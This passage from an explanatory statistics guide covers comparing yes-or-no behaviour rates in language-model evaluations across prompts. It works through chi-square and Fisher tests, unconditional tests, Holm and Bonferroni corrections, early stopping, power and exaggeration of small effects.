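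The 97% is also weaker evidence that the prompt has an effect than it seems. Two independent uniform priors give zero probability to the rates being exactly equal, so the calculation only compares "higher" with "lower". If the true rates were equal, the result would be above 97% or below 3% in about 6% of studies.

The uniform priors also imply an 81% probability, before any data, that the two rates differ by more than ten points, which few researchers would believe about a small change of wording. If the researcher instead expects the difference to be near zero, with a standard deviation of two points, the same data give a probability of about 87% that the new prompt has the higher rate, by the normal approximation. Anyone who reports such a probability should state the prior with it.

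Bowyer and colleagues repeated their simulation with the same sample sizes to compare two models, drawing each model's true rate independently. With few questions, the normal-approximation interval for the difference contained the true difference far less often than its stated level. The Bayesian interval's coverage stayed close to the stated level at every sample size, for both the difference and the odds ratio. Intervals for the odds ratio based on Fisher's exact test were too wide. With three questions, 43.5% of them were infinitely wide, and with 100 questions, 1.9% were.

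The simulation favours the Bayesian method because its prior was the same distribution that produced the true rates, which makes its average coverage correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations in which the prior did not match, and report that Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal approximation's. They did not test Newcombe's interval, which they describe as harder to implement and missing from standard libraries. For R users, CRAN, the main archive of R packages, has a package with methods derived from Newcombe's.

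### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

The difference between two rates doesn't show how large the change is relative to the starting rate. Rises from 1% to 3% and from 50% to 52% are both differences of two percentage points, but the ratio of the two rates, p₂/p₁, is 3 for the first and 1.04 for the second.

A third measure, the odds ratio, divides the odds of a behaviour in one condition by the odds in the other, where the odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. For 1% and 3% it is (0.03/0.97)/(0.01/0.99) = 3.06, close to the ratio of the rates, which is 3. NCSS's *Two Proportions*, a software manual, explains that when both rates are low, the two probabilities of a no are nearly equal and cancel out. The measures differ more at higher rates. A rise from 50% to 80% has a ratio of 1.6 but an odds ratio of 4, so a reader who takes the odds ratio to mean "four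 times as often" will badly overestimate the change.

With 300 judgments per condition, the three measures are as follows:

| Change in rate | Yeses | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 3 and 9 | +2.0 (−0.4 to +4.7) | 3.0 (0.8 to 11.0) | 3.06 |
| 10% to 15% | 30 and 45 | +5.0 (−0.3 to +10.3) | 1.5 (0.97 to 2.3) | 1.59 |
| 50% to 52% | 150 and 156 | +2.0 (−6.0 to +9.9) | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.22) | 1.08 |

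The intervals for the difference use Newcombe's method. The intervals for the ratio use the normal approximation on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is √(1/k₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/k₂ − 1/n₂), where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of yes answers and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of judgments in the two conditions. Fagerland and colleagues warn that this method performs poorly unless the sample is large, so the limits of 0.8 and 11.0 are rough, because one condition has only three yes answers.

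For a rare behaviour, 300 judgments can be enough to estimate the difference between two rates to within a few percentage points, but still leave their ratio almost unknown. If a prompt raises the number of yeses from three to nine, the observed rate triples, but the data are also consistent with a small decrease or a tenfold increase. When the rates are near 50%, the ratio can be estimated fairly precisely, but not the difference in points.

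Unlike the ratio, the odds ratio shows the same size of effect whether the researcher counts responses with the behaviour or without it. If the researcher counts responses without it, the rise from 1% to 3% becomes a fall from 99% to 97%. The odds ratio inverts, from 3.06 to 1/3.06, while the ratio changes from 3 to 0.98 and the effect seems to vanish. The best measure depends on the use. An operator who wants to know how many extra users will see the behaviour needs the difference, because two points are 20,000 responses in a million whatever the baseline. A researcher who studies what triggers a rare behaviour may care more about the ratio. If a report gives both counts and both totals, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

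## Chi-square and Fisher's exact tests, and their false positives

Researchers mostly use Pearson's chi-square test or Fisher's exact test to get a p-value for two independent sets of yes-or-no judgments. In the running example, the chi-square test gives 0.064 and Fisher's test gives 0.083. Both are above 0.05, so the choice of test hardly matters here. For a rare behaviour, one test can give a p-value well below 0.05 and the other a p-value above it.

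### Pearson's chi-square test

Both tests start from a two-by-two table of counts:

| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| New system prompt | 45 | 255 | 300 |
| Total | 75 | 525 | 600 |

If the new prompt changes nothing, both conditions share the pooled rate of 12.5%, and each should have about 37.5 yeses and 262.5 noes. Statisticians call these the expected counts. Pearson's statistic takes the distance between the observed and expected count in each of the four cells, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

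χ² = Σ (observed − expected)²/expected

All four cells are 7.5 away from their expected counts, so

χ² = 7.5²/37.5 + 7.5²/37.5 + 7.5²/262.5 + 7.5²/262.5 = 1.50 + 1.50 + 0.21 + 0.21 = 3.43

Once the totals are known, any one cell determines the other three, so the statistic has one degree of freedom. If the true rates are equal, it has approximately the same distribution as the square of a standard normal variable. Such a square exceeds 3.84 (1.96²) 5% of the time and 3.43 about 6.4% of the time, so the p-value is 0.064.

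The same p-value comes from dividing the difference between the rates by its standard error, with the pooled rate of 12.5% in both conditions:

z = 0.05/√(0.125 × 0.875 × (1/300 + 1/300)) = 0.05/0.0270 = 1.85

The chi-square statistic, 3.43, is the square of the z statistic, 1.85, and this relationship always holds. If n is the number of judgments per condition, d the difference between the rates and p̄ the pooled rate, then every cell differs from its expected count by nd/2, and the four terms of the chi-square sum add up to nd²/(2p̄(1 − p̄)), which is z². A paper that reports a "two-proportion z-test" with a pooled standard error has therefore run a chi-square test.

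Newcombe's interval doesn't use the pooled rate, so it can disagree with the chi-square test near the significance threshold. If the new prompt had produced 46 yeses instead of 45, the p-value would be 0.0495, but the 95% interval for the difference would still barely include zero.

Frank Yates proposed a correction in 1934 to account for counts changing in whole steps while the normal curve is smooth. It moves each observed count half a unit closer to its expected count before the difference is squared. In the running example, this difference falls from 7.5 to 7, χ² falls to 2.99 and the p-value rises to 0.084. Some software applies the correction by default, so two people can report different chi-square p-values for the same table.

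### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's test does without the normal curve. Imagine writing the 600 judgments on cards, 75 of them marked yes, then shuffling the cards and dealing 300 to each condition. If the prompt has no effect, the real data are like one of these deals. The number of yeses that the new-prompt condition receives follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(k) = C(75, k) × C(525, 300 − k)/C(600, 300)

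Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b cards from a. The numerator is the number of deals that give the new prompt k of the 75 yeses and 300 − k of the 525 noes, and the denominator is the number of all deals. The probability of exactly 45 yeses is 1.8%, and the probability of 45 or more is 4.2%. Both conditions have 300 judgments, so 30 or fewer is as likely as 45 or more, and the two-sided p-value is 0.083.

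When the two conditions have different numbers of judgments, the distribution is lopsided, and two common ways to get a two-sided p-value are to double the smaller tail or to add the probabilities of every split no more likely than the observed one. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, point out that R and SAS use the second method for the p-value but the first for the confidence interval, so the p-value and the interval can contradict each other. With 300 judgments in each condition, the two methods give the same p-value.

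The shuffling argument holds both margins of the table (the row totals and the column totals) fixed. The researcher fixed the row totals by choosing 300 judgments per condition, but the column totals can vary between runs, and another run might have produced 68 or 81 yeses instead of 75. Fisher's test compares the observed table only with tables that also contain 75 yeses.

The binomial probability of any particular table depends on the true rate, which the researcher doesn't know. Fixing both margins removes this unknown rate from the calculation (Lydersen, 2018, *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables*). The p-value is then exact in the sense that the test produces false positives at most 5% of the time, whatever the shared true rate.

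### Rare behaviours

Suppose the model never shows the behaviour in the baseline condition and shows it five times in 300 under the new prompt. The expected count of yeses is 2.5 per condition and χ² is 5.04, which gives a p-value of 0.025. Fisher's test gives 0.061. The table below adds the neighbouring counts and a compromise, the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which includes only half the probability of the observed split:

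| Yeses in 300 and 300 | Expected yeses per condition | Chi-square | Chi-square with Yates's correction | Fisher mid-p | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 2 | 0.045 | 0.132 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| 0 and 5 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| 0 and 6 | 3 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| 30 and 45 | 37.5 | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.083 |

If one condition has no yeses, four in the other are enough for a significant difference by the chi-square test, but Fisher's test requires six.

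The two tests disagree because so few outcomes are possible. Five yeses can split between two conditions in only three ways if we ignore which condition has more: 0 and 5 (Fisher p = 0.061), 1 and 4 (p = 0.37), or 2 and 3 (p = 1). None of these p-values is below 0.05, so a study with five yeses in total cannot reach significance on Fisher's test. The chi-square test approximates the three probabilities with a smooth curve, whose tail holds less probability than the 0 and 5 split actually has.

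Larger counts have more possible splits, but gaps between the p-values remain. If the running example had 77 yeses in total, a split of 30 and 47 would give a Fisher p-value of 0.0503, and the next split, 29 and 48, would give 0.028, so a 5% threshold would in effect be a 2.8% threshold.

In theory, a random draw could fill the gaps. Fay and Hunsberger describe a version of Fisher's test that decides borderline cases this way and is optimal in a technical sense. People don't use it because two researchers who applied it separately to the same data could reach opposite conclusions. For data of 1 in 6 against 7 in 9, this would happen 42% of the time.

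It would be natural to conclude that the chi-square test gives too many false positives for rare behaviours. For 300 judgments per condition, direct calculation shows otherwise. For each possible total number of yeses, one finds the splits that a test would declare significant, and then weights their probability by how often that total occurs:

| True rate in both conditions | False positives, chi-square | False positives, Fisher mid-p | False positives, Fisher |
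|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 12.5% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

The uncorrected chi-square test keeps the false-positive rate at about 5% or below. When a study has four yeses in total, all four fall in the same condition about 12% of the time, giving a false positive. Studies with one, two or three yeses can never give one, which roughly offsets the higher rate over many studies. Fisher's test keeps the rate below 5% for every total separately, so no total has a high enough rate to offset those where it is far lower. When the true rate of yeses is 1%, a researcher who uses Fisher's test at the 5% level is accepting only about a 1% risk of a false positive, and she will miss more real differences as a result.

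### The dispute over which test to use

Textbooks disagree about when to use each test. The most common rule allows the chi-square test if every expected count is at least five, and recommends Fisher's test otherwise. Lydersen attributes this rule to William Cochran, who said that five was arbitrary. LibreTexts' *Fisher's Exact Test* recommends Fisher's test whenever the total sample is below 1,000. A probe with 300 judgments in each of two conditions would use Fisher's test under the first rule only if it found fewer than ten yeses or fewer than ten noes in total, but would always use it under the second.

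Ian Campbell compared seven two-sided tests by computer in 2007 and proposed a much lower cut-off. He recommended multiplying the chi-square statistic by (N − 1)/N, where N is the total number of judgments, when every expected count is at least one, and using Fisher's test otherwise. With 600 judgments the multiplier is 599/600, which makes no visible difference. The cut-off matters more for a probe because it permits the chi-square test with as few as two yeses in total. The false positive rates calculated above support this cut-off for two equal conditions of 300.

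Few people still defend Yates's correction. It closely approximates the p-value from Fisher's test, which was useful when people calculated by hand. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina (2007), in *Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in Clinical Trials*, compared five tests and found Yates's correction always inferior to Fisher's test. They considered Fisher's test itself so conservative that researchers should look for alternatives.

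The main alternatives are unconditional tests, which fix only the row totals. George Barnard proposed the first in the 1940s. The researcher assumes that both rows share one true rate and adds up the probabilities of all tables at least as extreme as the observed one, whatever their total number of yeses. She repeats this for every possible rate and takes the largest sum as the p-value. This keeps the false positive rate from exceeding 5%. The gaps between possible p-values are also smaller, because many more tables are possible than when the column totals are fixed too.

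Unconditional tests differ in how they define "at least as extreme". R. D. Boschloo ranked the tables by their Fisher p-values, which gives a test that never has less power than Fisher's and usually has more. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) cites earlier work in which a poor choice of ranking statistic made an unconditional test less powerful than Fisher's. The paper proposes searching by computer for the test with the highest average power that still controls false positives.

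In *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables* (2009), Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake argued that fast computers had removed the old objection that unconditional tests took too much calculation. According to Fay and Hunsberger, they recommended Boschloo's test or an unconditional version of Pearson's, and noted that the mid-p version of Fisher's test gives similar answers. In later slides, Lydersen uses the example of a trial of adrenaline for children in cardiac arrest. One of 34 children survived for 24 hours on a high dose, and seven of 34 on the standard dose. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.054 and an unconditional test gives 0.028, so only the unconditional result is significant at the 0.05 level.

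Yates made a serious argument for fixing the margins anyway, in a paper that Fay and Hunsberger summarise. He argued that the total number of yeses contains almost no information about whether the conditions differ, so a p-value should compare the observed table only with others that have the same total. In his view, the extra power of unconditional tests comes largely from attaching too much importance to a fixed 5% threshold, and researchers should report the p-value itself rather than only whether it falls below the threshold. Most of the statisticians who discussed Yates's paper agreed with him, including Barnard, who had by then abandoned his own test.

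*Hypothesis testing and confidence sets* (2021) takes the opposite position and calls Fisher's test incorrect for two independent samples. The test fits a tasting experiment in which a woman has to sort cups of tea into two types and knows beforehand how many there are of each. An evaluator doesn't know beforehand how many yeses there will be.

Yates wanted a p-value that measures the evidence in one particular table, while his opponents want a known error rate over many studies. Evaluators who declare a difference whenever p is below 0.05 are relying on that error rate, so Fisher's test is needlessly strict for them. Someone who reads a single p-value as a measure of evidence has more reason to treat the table's margins as fixed.

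The mid-p version gives up the strict guarantee on false positives, but this rarely does much harm. Fay and Hunsberger describe a check of 3,125 combinations of sample size and true rate, where the mid-p tests kept the false positive rate at or below 5% in about 90% to 95% of combinations. They suggest the mid-p version for researchers who don't need a guarantee.

For 300 independent judgments per condition, a workable rule is to use the chi-square test without Yates's correction if the two conditions together have at least ten yeses and ten noes. With fewer than ten of either, the mid-p version of Fisher's test is a cautious choice. The ordinary Fisher test or Boschloo's test suits a researcher who needs to guarantee the false positive limit, for example because a positive result would block a release. At baseline rates near 10%, the choice of test makes very little difference. If the baseline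 has 30 yeses, the new prompt needs 46 for significance by chi-square, 47 by mid-p and 48 by Fisher. It matters more that the researcher chooses the test before she sees the counts. Running all three and reporting the smallest p-value is in effect the same as always using the most lenient test.

### Independent and paired data

Like Newcombe's interval, these tests are for independent conditions. If both conditions use the same prompts, the data are paired, and the usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the two conditions received opposite judgments.

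Two recent papers use different tests for paired and independent data. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) asked four models to solve allocation problems, such as assigning houses to people according to their ranked preferences. They used McNemar's test to compare models on the same problems. They used Fisher's test to compare accuracy on problems with ten participants and problems with 30, because the two sizes involved different problems. Accuracy differed significantly between the sizes in 32 of 53 comparisons. If size had no effect, chance would produce fewer than three significant differences on average.

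They were less consistent about prompt formats, where they counted a difference as significant only if the two 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. This happened in 39 of 79 comparisons, but the criterion is too strict, so the format probably mattered more often than that.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle individual characters, for example when counting the letters in a string. It used the chi-square test to compare English words with random strings, which are separate sets of items. It used McNemar's test to compare two models, or one model with its reasoning mode on and off, on the same strings.

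### Many comparisons in one study

A 5% threshold limits the chance of a false positive in one comparison, but a probe often involves many comparisons because the researcher measures several behaviours or tries several system prompts. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

Comparisons within a probe are rarely independent. If 20 new system prompts share one baseline and its measured rate happens to be low, all 20 will seem to raise the rate. This positive correlation makes a study less likely to have any false positives than if the comparisons were independent, but a study that has one tends to have several.

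The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent. Larni and colleagues made 197 comparisons of English and random strings. At the 0.05 threshold, about ten would be significant by chance even if the type of string never mattered. The correction lowered the threshold to about 0.00025. Twenty-five comparisons remained significant, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them.

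Sture Holm's procedure, from 1979, gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, she compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Suppose she measured three other behaviours along with the one in the running example:

| Comparison | p-value | Holm's threshold | Decision | Adjusted p-value |
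|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Declare a difference | 0.016 |
| Dropping a correct answer | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Declare a difference | 0.045 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Stop | 0.060 |
| Running example | 0.064 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 | No difference declared | 0.064 |

Without a correction she would declare three differences. With Bonferroni, which requires a p-value of at most 0.0125, she would declare only the first. She can compare the adjusted p-values in the last column directly with 0.05. Each is the original p-value multiplied by the number of comparisons still left at that step, or the adjusted p-value in the row above if that is larger.

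Holm's method relaxes its threshold after each comparison it declares significant, but still keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose the true rates are equal in m₀ of the comparisons. When the procedure first declares a difference in one of these, all m₀ are still on the list, so the threshold at that step is at most 0.05/m₀. The probability that any of the m₀ p-values falls below 0.05/m₀ is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀, which is 5%. This holds even if the comparisons aren't independent.

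*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing evaluation results. As an example, it applies Holm's procedure to a published table of nine models' accuracies on MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 test questions. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 percentage points. All three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, because Holm's procedure works from the smallest p-value up and an adjusted value can never be lower than the previous one.

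The normal approximation gives unadjusted p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029 for the three gaps. Each would have been significant as a single comparison, so the result depends entirely on the correction. The result is also close to the threshold, since the same approximation gives an adjusted p-value of 0.052 instead of 0.065. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, so he had to treat the models' answers as independent. He notes that a paired test on the individual answers would probably be more powerful, and treats the count of three as an upper limit.

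When comparisons overlap heavily, even Holm's procedure is stricter than necessary. Arawjo gives the example of eight models crossed with five prompts, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs, all tested on the same items. The evalstats package uses two other methods here. One is Shaffer's procedure, which uses the logical links between comparisons. If A differs from B, then C cannot equal both, so at most one of the two remaining pairs can be truly equal. After declaring the first difference among three conditions, the researcher can therefore test the other two pairs at 0.05 each, whereas Holm's procedure would test the first of them at 0.025.

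The Romano-Wolf procedure resamples the data to estimate how large the largest difference would be by chance, accounting for correlations among the results. Arawjo recommends it only for 30 items or more. The supporting simulations covered 15 to 100 paired items, so they don't directly show how much either method gains with 300.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead accepts some false positives, but keeps their expected proportion among the differences declared significant at or below 5%, provided the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. In the four-behaviour example, three differences would be significant, one more than under Holm's procedure. Benjamini-Hochberg suits an exploratory probe whose findings someone will test again. Holm's procedure is better when even one false claim would be a serious problem.

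No formula determines which comparisons should be corrected together. If the running example was the one comparison that the researcher planned, and the other three behaviours were extras, she can reasonably test it at 0.05 and correct only the extras. If she picked it afterwards because it had an interesting p-value, the correction has to cover every comparison she looked at, including those she doesn't report.

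### Checking early and stopping

Repeated checks of the same comparison also multiply the chances of a false positive. Suppose the researcher collects 50 judgments in each condition, runs the test, and stops if p is below 0.05. Otherwise she collects another 50 in each and tests again, up to 300. If the true rates are equal, she has six chances to find a difference by luck. The six results are correlated because each includes all the earlier data, so the false positive rate is lower than the 26% that six independent tests would give. By the normal approximation it is still about 15%:

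| Equally spaced checks | Probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 6 | 15% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If she never gives up, she will eventually find a p-value below 0.05 with certainty, even though the prompt does nothing.

Early stopping exaggerates real effects too. With 50 judgments per condition and five yeses in the baseline, the new prompt needs at least 13 yeses, a rise from 10% to 26%, for a chi-square p-value below 0.05. If the true rise is five percentage points, a researcher who gets that result and stops will report a rise at least three times the true one.

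The researcher in the running example could make a milder version of the same mistake. Her p-value of 0.064 is close to 0.05, so she might collect 300 more judgments per condition in the hope of getting below it. If her policy is to do this once, and only when the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10, her false positive rate rises from 5% to about 5.8%. The increase is small, but readers can only allow for it if she reports what she did.

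The easiest way to avoid false positives from repeated testing is to fix the number of judgments beforehand and test once, at the end. Model responses are often cheap and quick to collect, so waiting for all 300 is usually practical. When human judges or long agent runs make judgments expensive, a sequential design allows planned early checks with stricter thresholds. For six equally spaced checks, Pocock's design requires a p-value below about 0.014 at every check. The O'Brien-Fleming design is extremely strict at first and relaxes later, with thresholds of about 0.004 at the third check and 0.040 at the last. Both keep the overall false positive rate at about 5%.

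The O'Brien-Fleming design suits most probes better because a researcher who reaches 300 judgments can use nearly the ordinary significance threshold. Pocock's design lets her stop sooner if the effect is large, but a final p-value of 0.03 is not significant under it, although it would be in a study with a single test.

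## How large a difference 300 judgments can detect

With 300 judgments per condition, the power to detect a true rise from 10% to 15% is only 46%. The true rise would have to be about eight percentage points to reach 80% power, the usual target. Both figures come from a formula that links the number of judgments, the size of the true difference and the risks of error. Like the tests above, the formula assumes that the conditions are independent.

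### The sample-size formula

A researcher planning a study chooses α, the risk of a false positive (here 5%), and β, the risk of missing a real difference. Power is 1 − β, so 80% power means a β of 20%.

Write p₁ and p₂ for the true rates in the two conditions, d for the difference p₂ − p₁, and SE for the standard error of the observed difference. The formula follows in four steps:

1. To keep false positives at 5%, she declares a difference only if the observed gap is more than 1.96 SE from zero. The number 1.96 is z(α/2), the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2, or 2.5%.
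2. Over many studies, the observed gaps form a bell curve centred on d. About 80% of them are above d − 0.84 SE. The number 0.84 is z(β), the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 20%.
3. Power is therefore 80% when d − 0.84 SE equals the threshold of 1.96 SE, which means that d = 2.80 SE.
4. With n judgments per condition, SE is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n). Substituting this and solving for n gives

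n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/d²

For a rise from 10% to 15%, n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.05² = 683 judgments per condition, more than twice as many as in the running example. The derivation uses the same standard error in steps 1 and 2, whereas the chi-square test sets its threshold with the pooled rate. Using a separate standard error for each step gives 686, so the simplification makes little difference here.

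| True rates | Judgments per condition for 80% power | Power with 300 per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 8% | about 1,060 | 32% |
| 10% and 13% | about 1,770 | 21% |
| 10% and 15% | about 685 | 46% |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | 93% |
| 50% and 53% | about 4,350 | 11% |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 | 70% |

Because the formula divides by d², small differences are very expensive to detect. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgments.

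### The minimum detectable difference

Often the number of judgments is already fixed, and the researcher wants to know what difference it can detect. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power, here 80%. The same equation, d = 2.80 SE, gives this difference, but SE depends on the new rate and therefore on d itself, so finding d takes a few iterations. For a baseline rate of 10%, the first iteration uses 10% for the new rate as well, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points and a d of 6.9 points. The second uses a new rate of 16.9%, which gives a larger standard error and a d of 7.8 points. After one more iteration, d settles at 7.9 points.

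| Baseline | Minimum detectable rise with 300 per condition | New rate | New rate divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 points | 4.8% | 4.8 |
| 5% | 6.2 points | 11.2% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 points | 17.9% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 9.8 points | 29.8% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 11.3 points | 61.3% | 1.2 |

A change of a given number of percentage points is easier to detect from a low baseline, because a rare behaviour's count varies less by chance. The variance of a single judgment, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at a rate of 50% but only 0.09 at 10%. For the same reason, falls from a low baseline are easier to detect than rises, and a fall of 5.8 points from 10% is large enough to detect. The advantage disappears in relative terms, since a 5% behaviour has to more than double for the change to be detected reliably.

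The minimum detectable difference is larger than the smallest gap that can be significant. With 30 yeses in the baseline, the new prompt needs 46 for a chi-square p-value below 0.05, an observed gap of 5.3 points. If the true rise were also 5.3 points, about half of all studies would miss that threshold by chance. For 80% of studies to reach it, the true rise would have to be 2.6 points larger.

The formula is less reliable near 1% because it uses the normal approximation. For true rates of 1% and 4.8%, it gives 80% power, but summing the binomial probabilities directly gives 84% for the chi-square test and 76% for Fisher's test, so the choice of test matters for planning. A fall from 1% is very hard to detect. Even if a prompt eliminated the behaviour, the chi-square result would be significant only if the baseline had at least four yeses, which happens in 35% of studies.

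Simulation also works where the formula doesn't. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends it as a general method. The researcher chooses a test, assumes true values, generates thousands of artificial data sets, runs the test on each, and counts how often it detects the difference. She can do this for almost any design if she can describe how the data arise.

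### Four designs with 300 judgments

"300 judgments" can describe studies with very different power. From a baseline of 10%, the minimum detectable rises are:

| Design | Minimum detectable rise |
|---|---|
| 300 judgments per condition | 7.9 points |
| 300 judgments in total, 150 per condition | 11.7 points |
| 300 judgments in one condition, against a baseline known to be exactly 10% | 5.1 points |
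| 300 judgments per condition, ten comparisons at 0.5% each | 10.6 points |

Splitting 300 judgments between two conditions, rather than collecting 300 in each, raises the minimum detectable difference by about half. A reader who sees only "n = 300" in a paper should therefore check whether that refers to each condition or the whole study.

If the baseline rate is known exactly, only the new rate has chance error. The significance threshold is then 1.96 times the standard error at 10%, or 3.4 points above the baseline. Adding 0.84 times the standard error at the new rate, or 1.7 points, gives a minimum detectable rise of 5.1 points. This design suits a comparison with a fixed limit, such as a developer's rule that no more than 10% of responses may show a behaviour. It doesn't suit a baseline rate copied from an earlier study of 300 judgments, because that rate has its own chance error. A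 researcher who plans to test many system prompts can get close to the precision of a known baseline by collecting more baseline judgments. With 3,000 baseline judgments and 300 for the new prompt, the minimum detectable rise is about 5.5 points.

Testing ten comparisons at 0.5% each, as the Bonferroni correction requires, raises z(α/2) from 1.96 to 2.81. Power for a five-point rise falls from 46% to 17%, and a 7.9-point rise, which a single comparison would detect 80% of the time, now has a 50% chance. To detect 7.9 points with 80% power again, the researcher needs about 510 judgments per condition. (Holm's procedure recovers some of the loss when several of the differences are real.)

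### Choosing a difference to plan for

Every power calculation needs an assumed true difference, and this assumption is its weakest part. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) write that researchers commonly use either the estimate from an earlier study or the smallest effect that would matter in practice. They think both methods lead to studies that are too small or to misinterpreted results.

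Their objection to earlier estimates applies to probes. Suppose a pilot with 50 judgments per condition finds five yeses in the baseline and ten with the new prompt, a rise from 10% to 20%. The formula then gives a sample size of about 200 judgments per condition. But researchers follow up pilots that look interesting, and a pilot often looks interesting because chance has enlarged the gap. If the true rise is five percentage points, a study of that size has only 33% power.

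Planning for the smallest difference that matters is easier to defend. If an operator would change nothing over a rise of less than eight points, it matters little to her if a study misses a rise of three. But if the true difference is much smaller than the eight points she planned for, any estimate that reaches significance will be badly inflated. Card and colleagues advise calculating power for a range of plausible differences, which at least shows how much the power depends on the assumed difference.

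### Why significant results exaggerate small effects

Low power also distorts the results a study does find. From a baseline of 10%, an observed rise must be about five points or more to be significant. If the true rise is three points, any study that finds a significant rise will overstate it.

Gelman and Carlin's exaggeration ratio is the average size of statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign. At 80% power, significant estimates average 1.12 times the true effect and almost never have the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it falls below about 10%.

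Their main example also compares two percentages. A 2007 study of 2,972 Americans reported that 56% of the first children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). The standard error was 3.3 points, so a gap had to be at least 6.5 points to be significant. Earlier research on birth ratios had mostly found differences of about one point or less, though somewhat larger ones in famines. If the true difference was one point, a significant result would overstate it about eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

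The same calculation for a probe with a 10% baseline and 300 judgments per condition gives:

| True rise | Power | Average size of significant differences | Exaggeration ratio | Share with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 5.9 points | 5.9 | 13% |
| 3 points | 21% | 6.6 points | 2.2 | 0.4% |
| 5 points | 46% | 7.3 points | 1.5 | under 0.1% |
| 8 points | 81% | 8.9 points | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

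Significant differences average about the same size for any true rise from one to five points. A reader who sees a significant gap of six or seven points in a study of this size therefore learns little about where in that range the true rise lies.

The inflation arises when a researcher, a journal or a reader pays attention only to the significant estimates. If the researcher reports every estimate, significant or not, the estimates are right on average. Repeating the comparison and reporting the result whatever it is gives an estimate without this bias, but the repeat needs more judgments than the first study. If the true rise is three points, a second study with 300 judgments per condition will fail to detect it about four times in five, and people may wrongly conclude that the original effect was not real.

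Statisticians disagree about how useful these calculations are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, argues that they don't help researchers design studies properly or interpret results. Type S and Type M are Gelman and Carlin's names for errors of sign and magnitude. The reply prefers the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that would be significant, and an estimate adjusted for selection bias. In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (2016), Gelman himself wrote that he recommends the tools to others but would not typically use them, because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since Gelman and Carlin's 2014 paper recommends such calculations both before and after a study.

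For a probe, the critical effect size is easier to report than the exaggeration ratio, because it requires no guess about the true difference. A report could state, for example, "With 30 yeses in the baseline, only a rise of 5.3 points or more could have been significant." Readers can then see that a significant result may overstate the true difference. The exaggeration ratio estimates by how much, but it helps only readers who accept the assumed true effect.

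### Power calculated from the observed result

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes put the observed difference into the power formula and report that the study had low power. This "observed power" adds no information to the p-value, because both depend only on z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. Observed power is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable is below z − 1.96. A p-value of 0.01 therefore gives an observed power of 73%, 0.05 gives 50%, 0.30 gives 18% and 0.50 gives 10%.

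Observed power, which is calculated from the effect a study found, is always slightly below 50% when a result just misses significance, and lower when the p-value is larger. Researchers could therefore say "the result was not significant, but power was low" about every non-significant study, including those where the conditions don't differ at all. In 2001, Hoenig and Heisey criticised this use of observed power, which many publications still recommended. Gelman and Carlin agree, and note that researchers often use it to excuse a disappointing result. When a result is significant, the observed effect is probably too large, which makes the power look too high.

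The power of 46% is the chance that the design would detect a true rise of five points, and the researcher could have calculated it before collecting any data. In the running example, the observed gap also happens to be five points. If she calculated power from that observed gap, she would get the same 46%, but it would only restate the p-value of 0.064.

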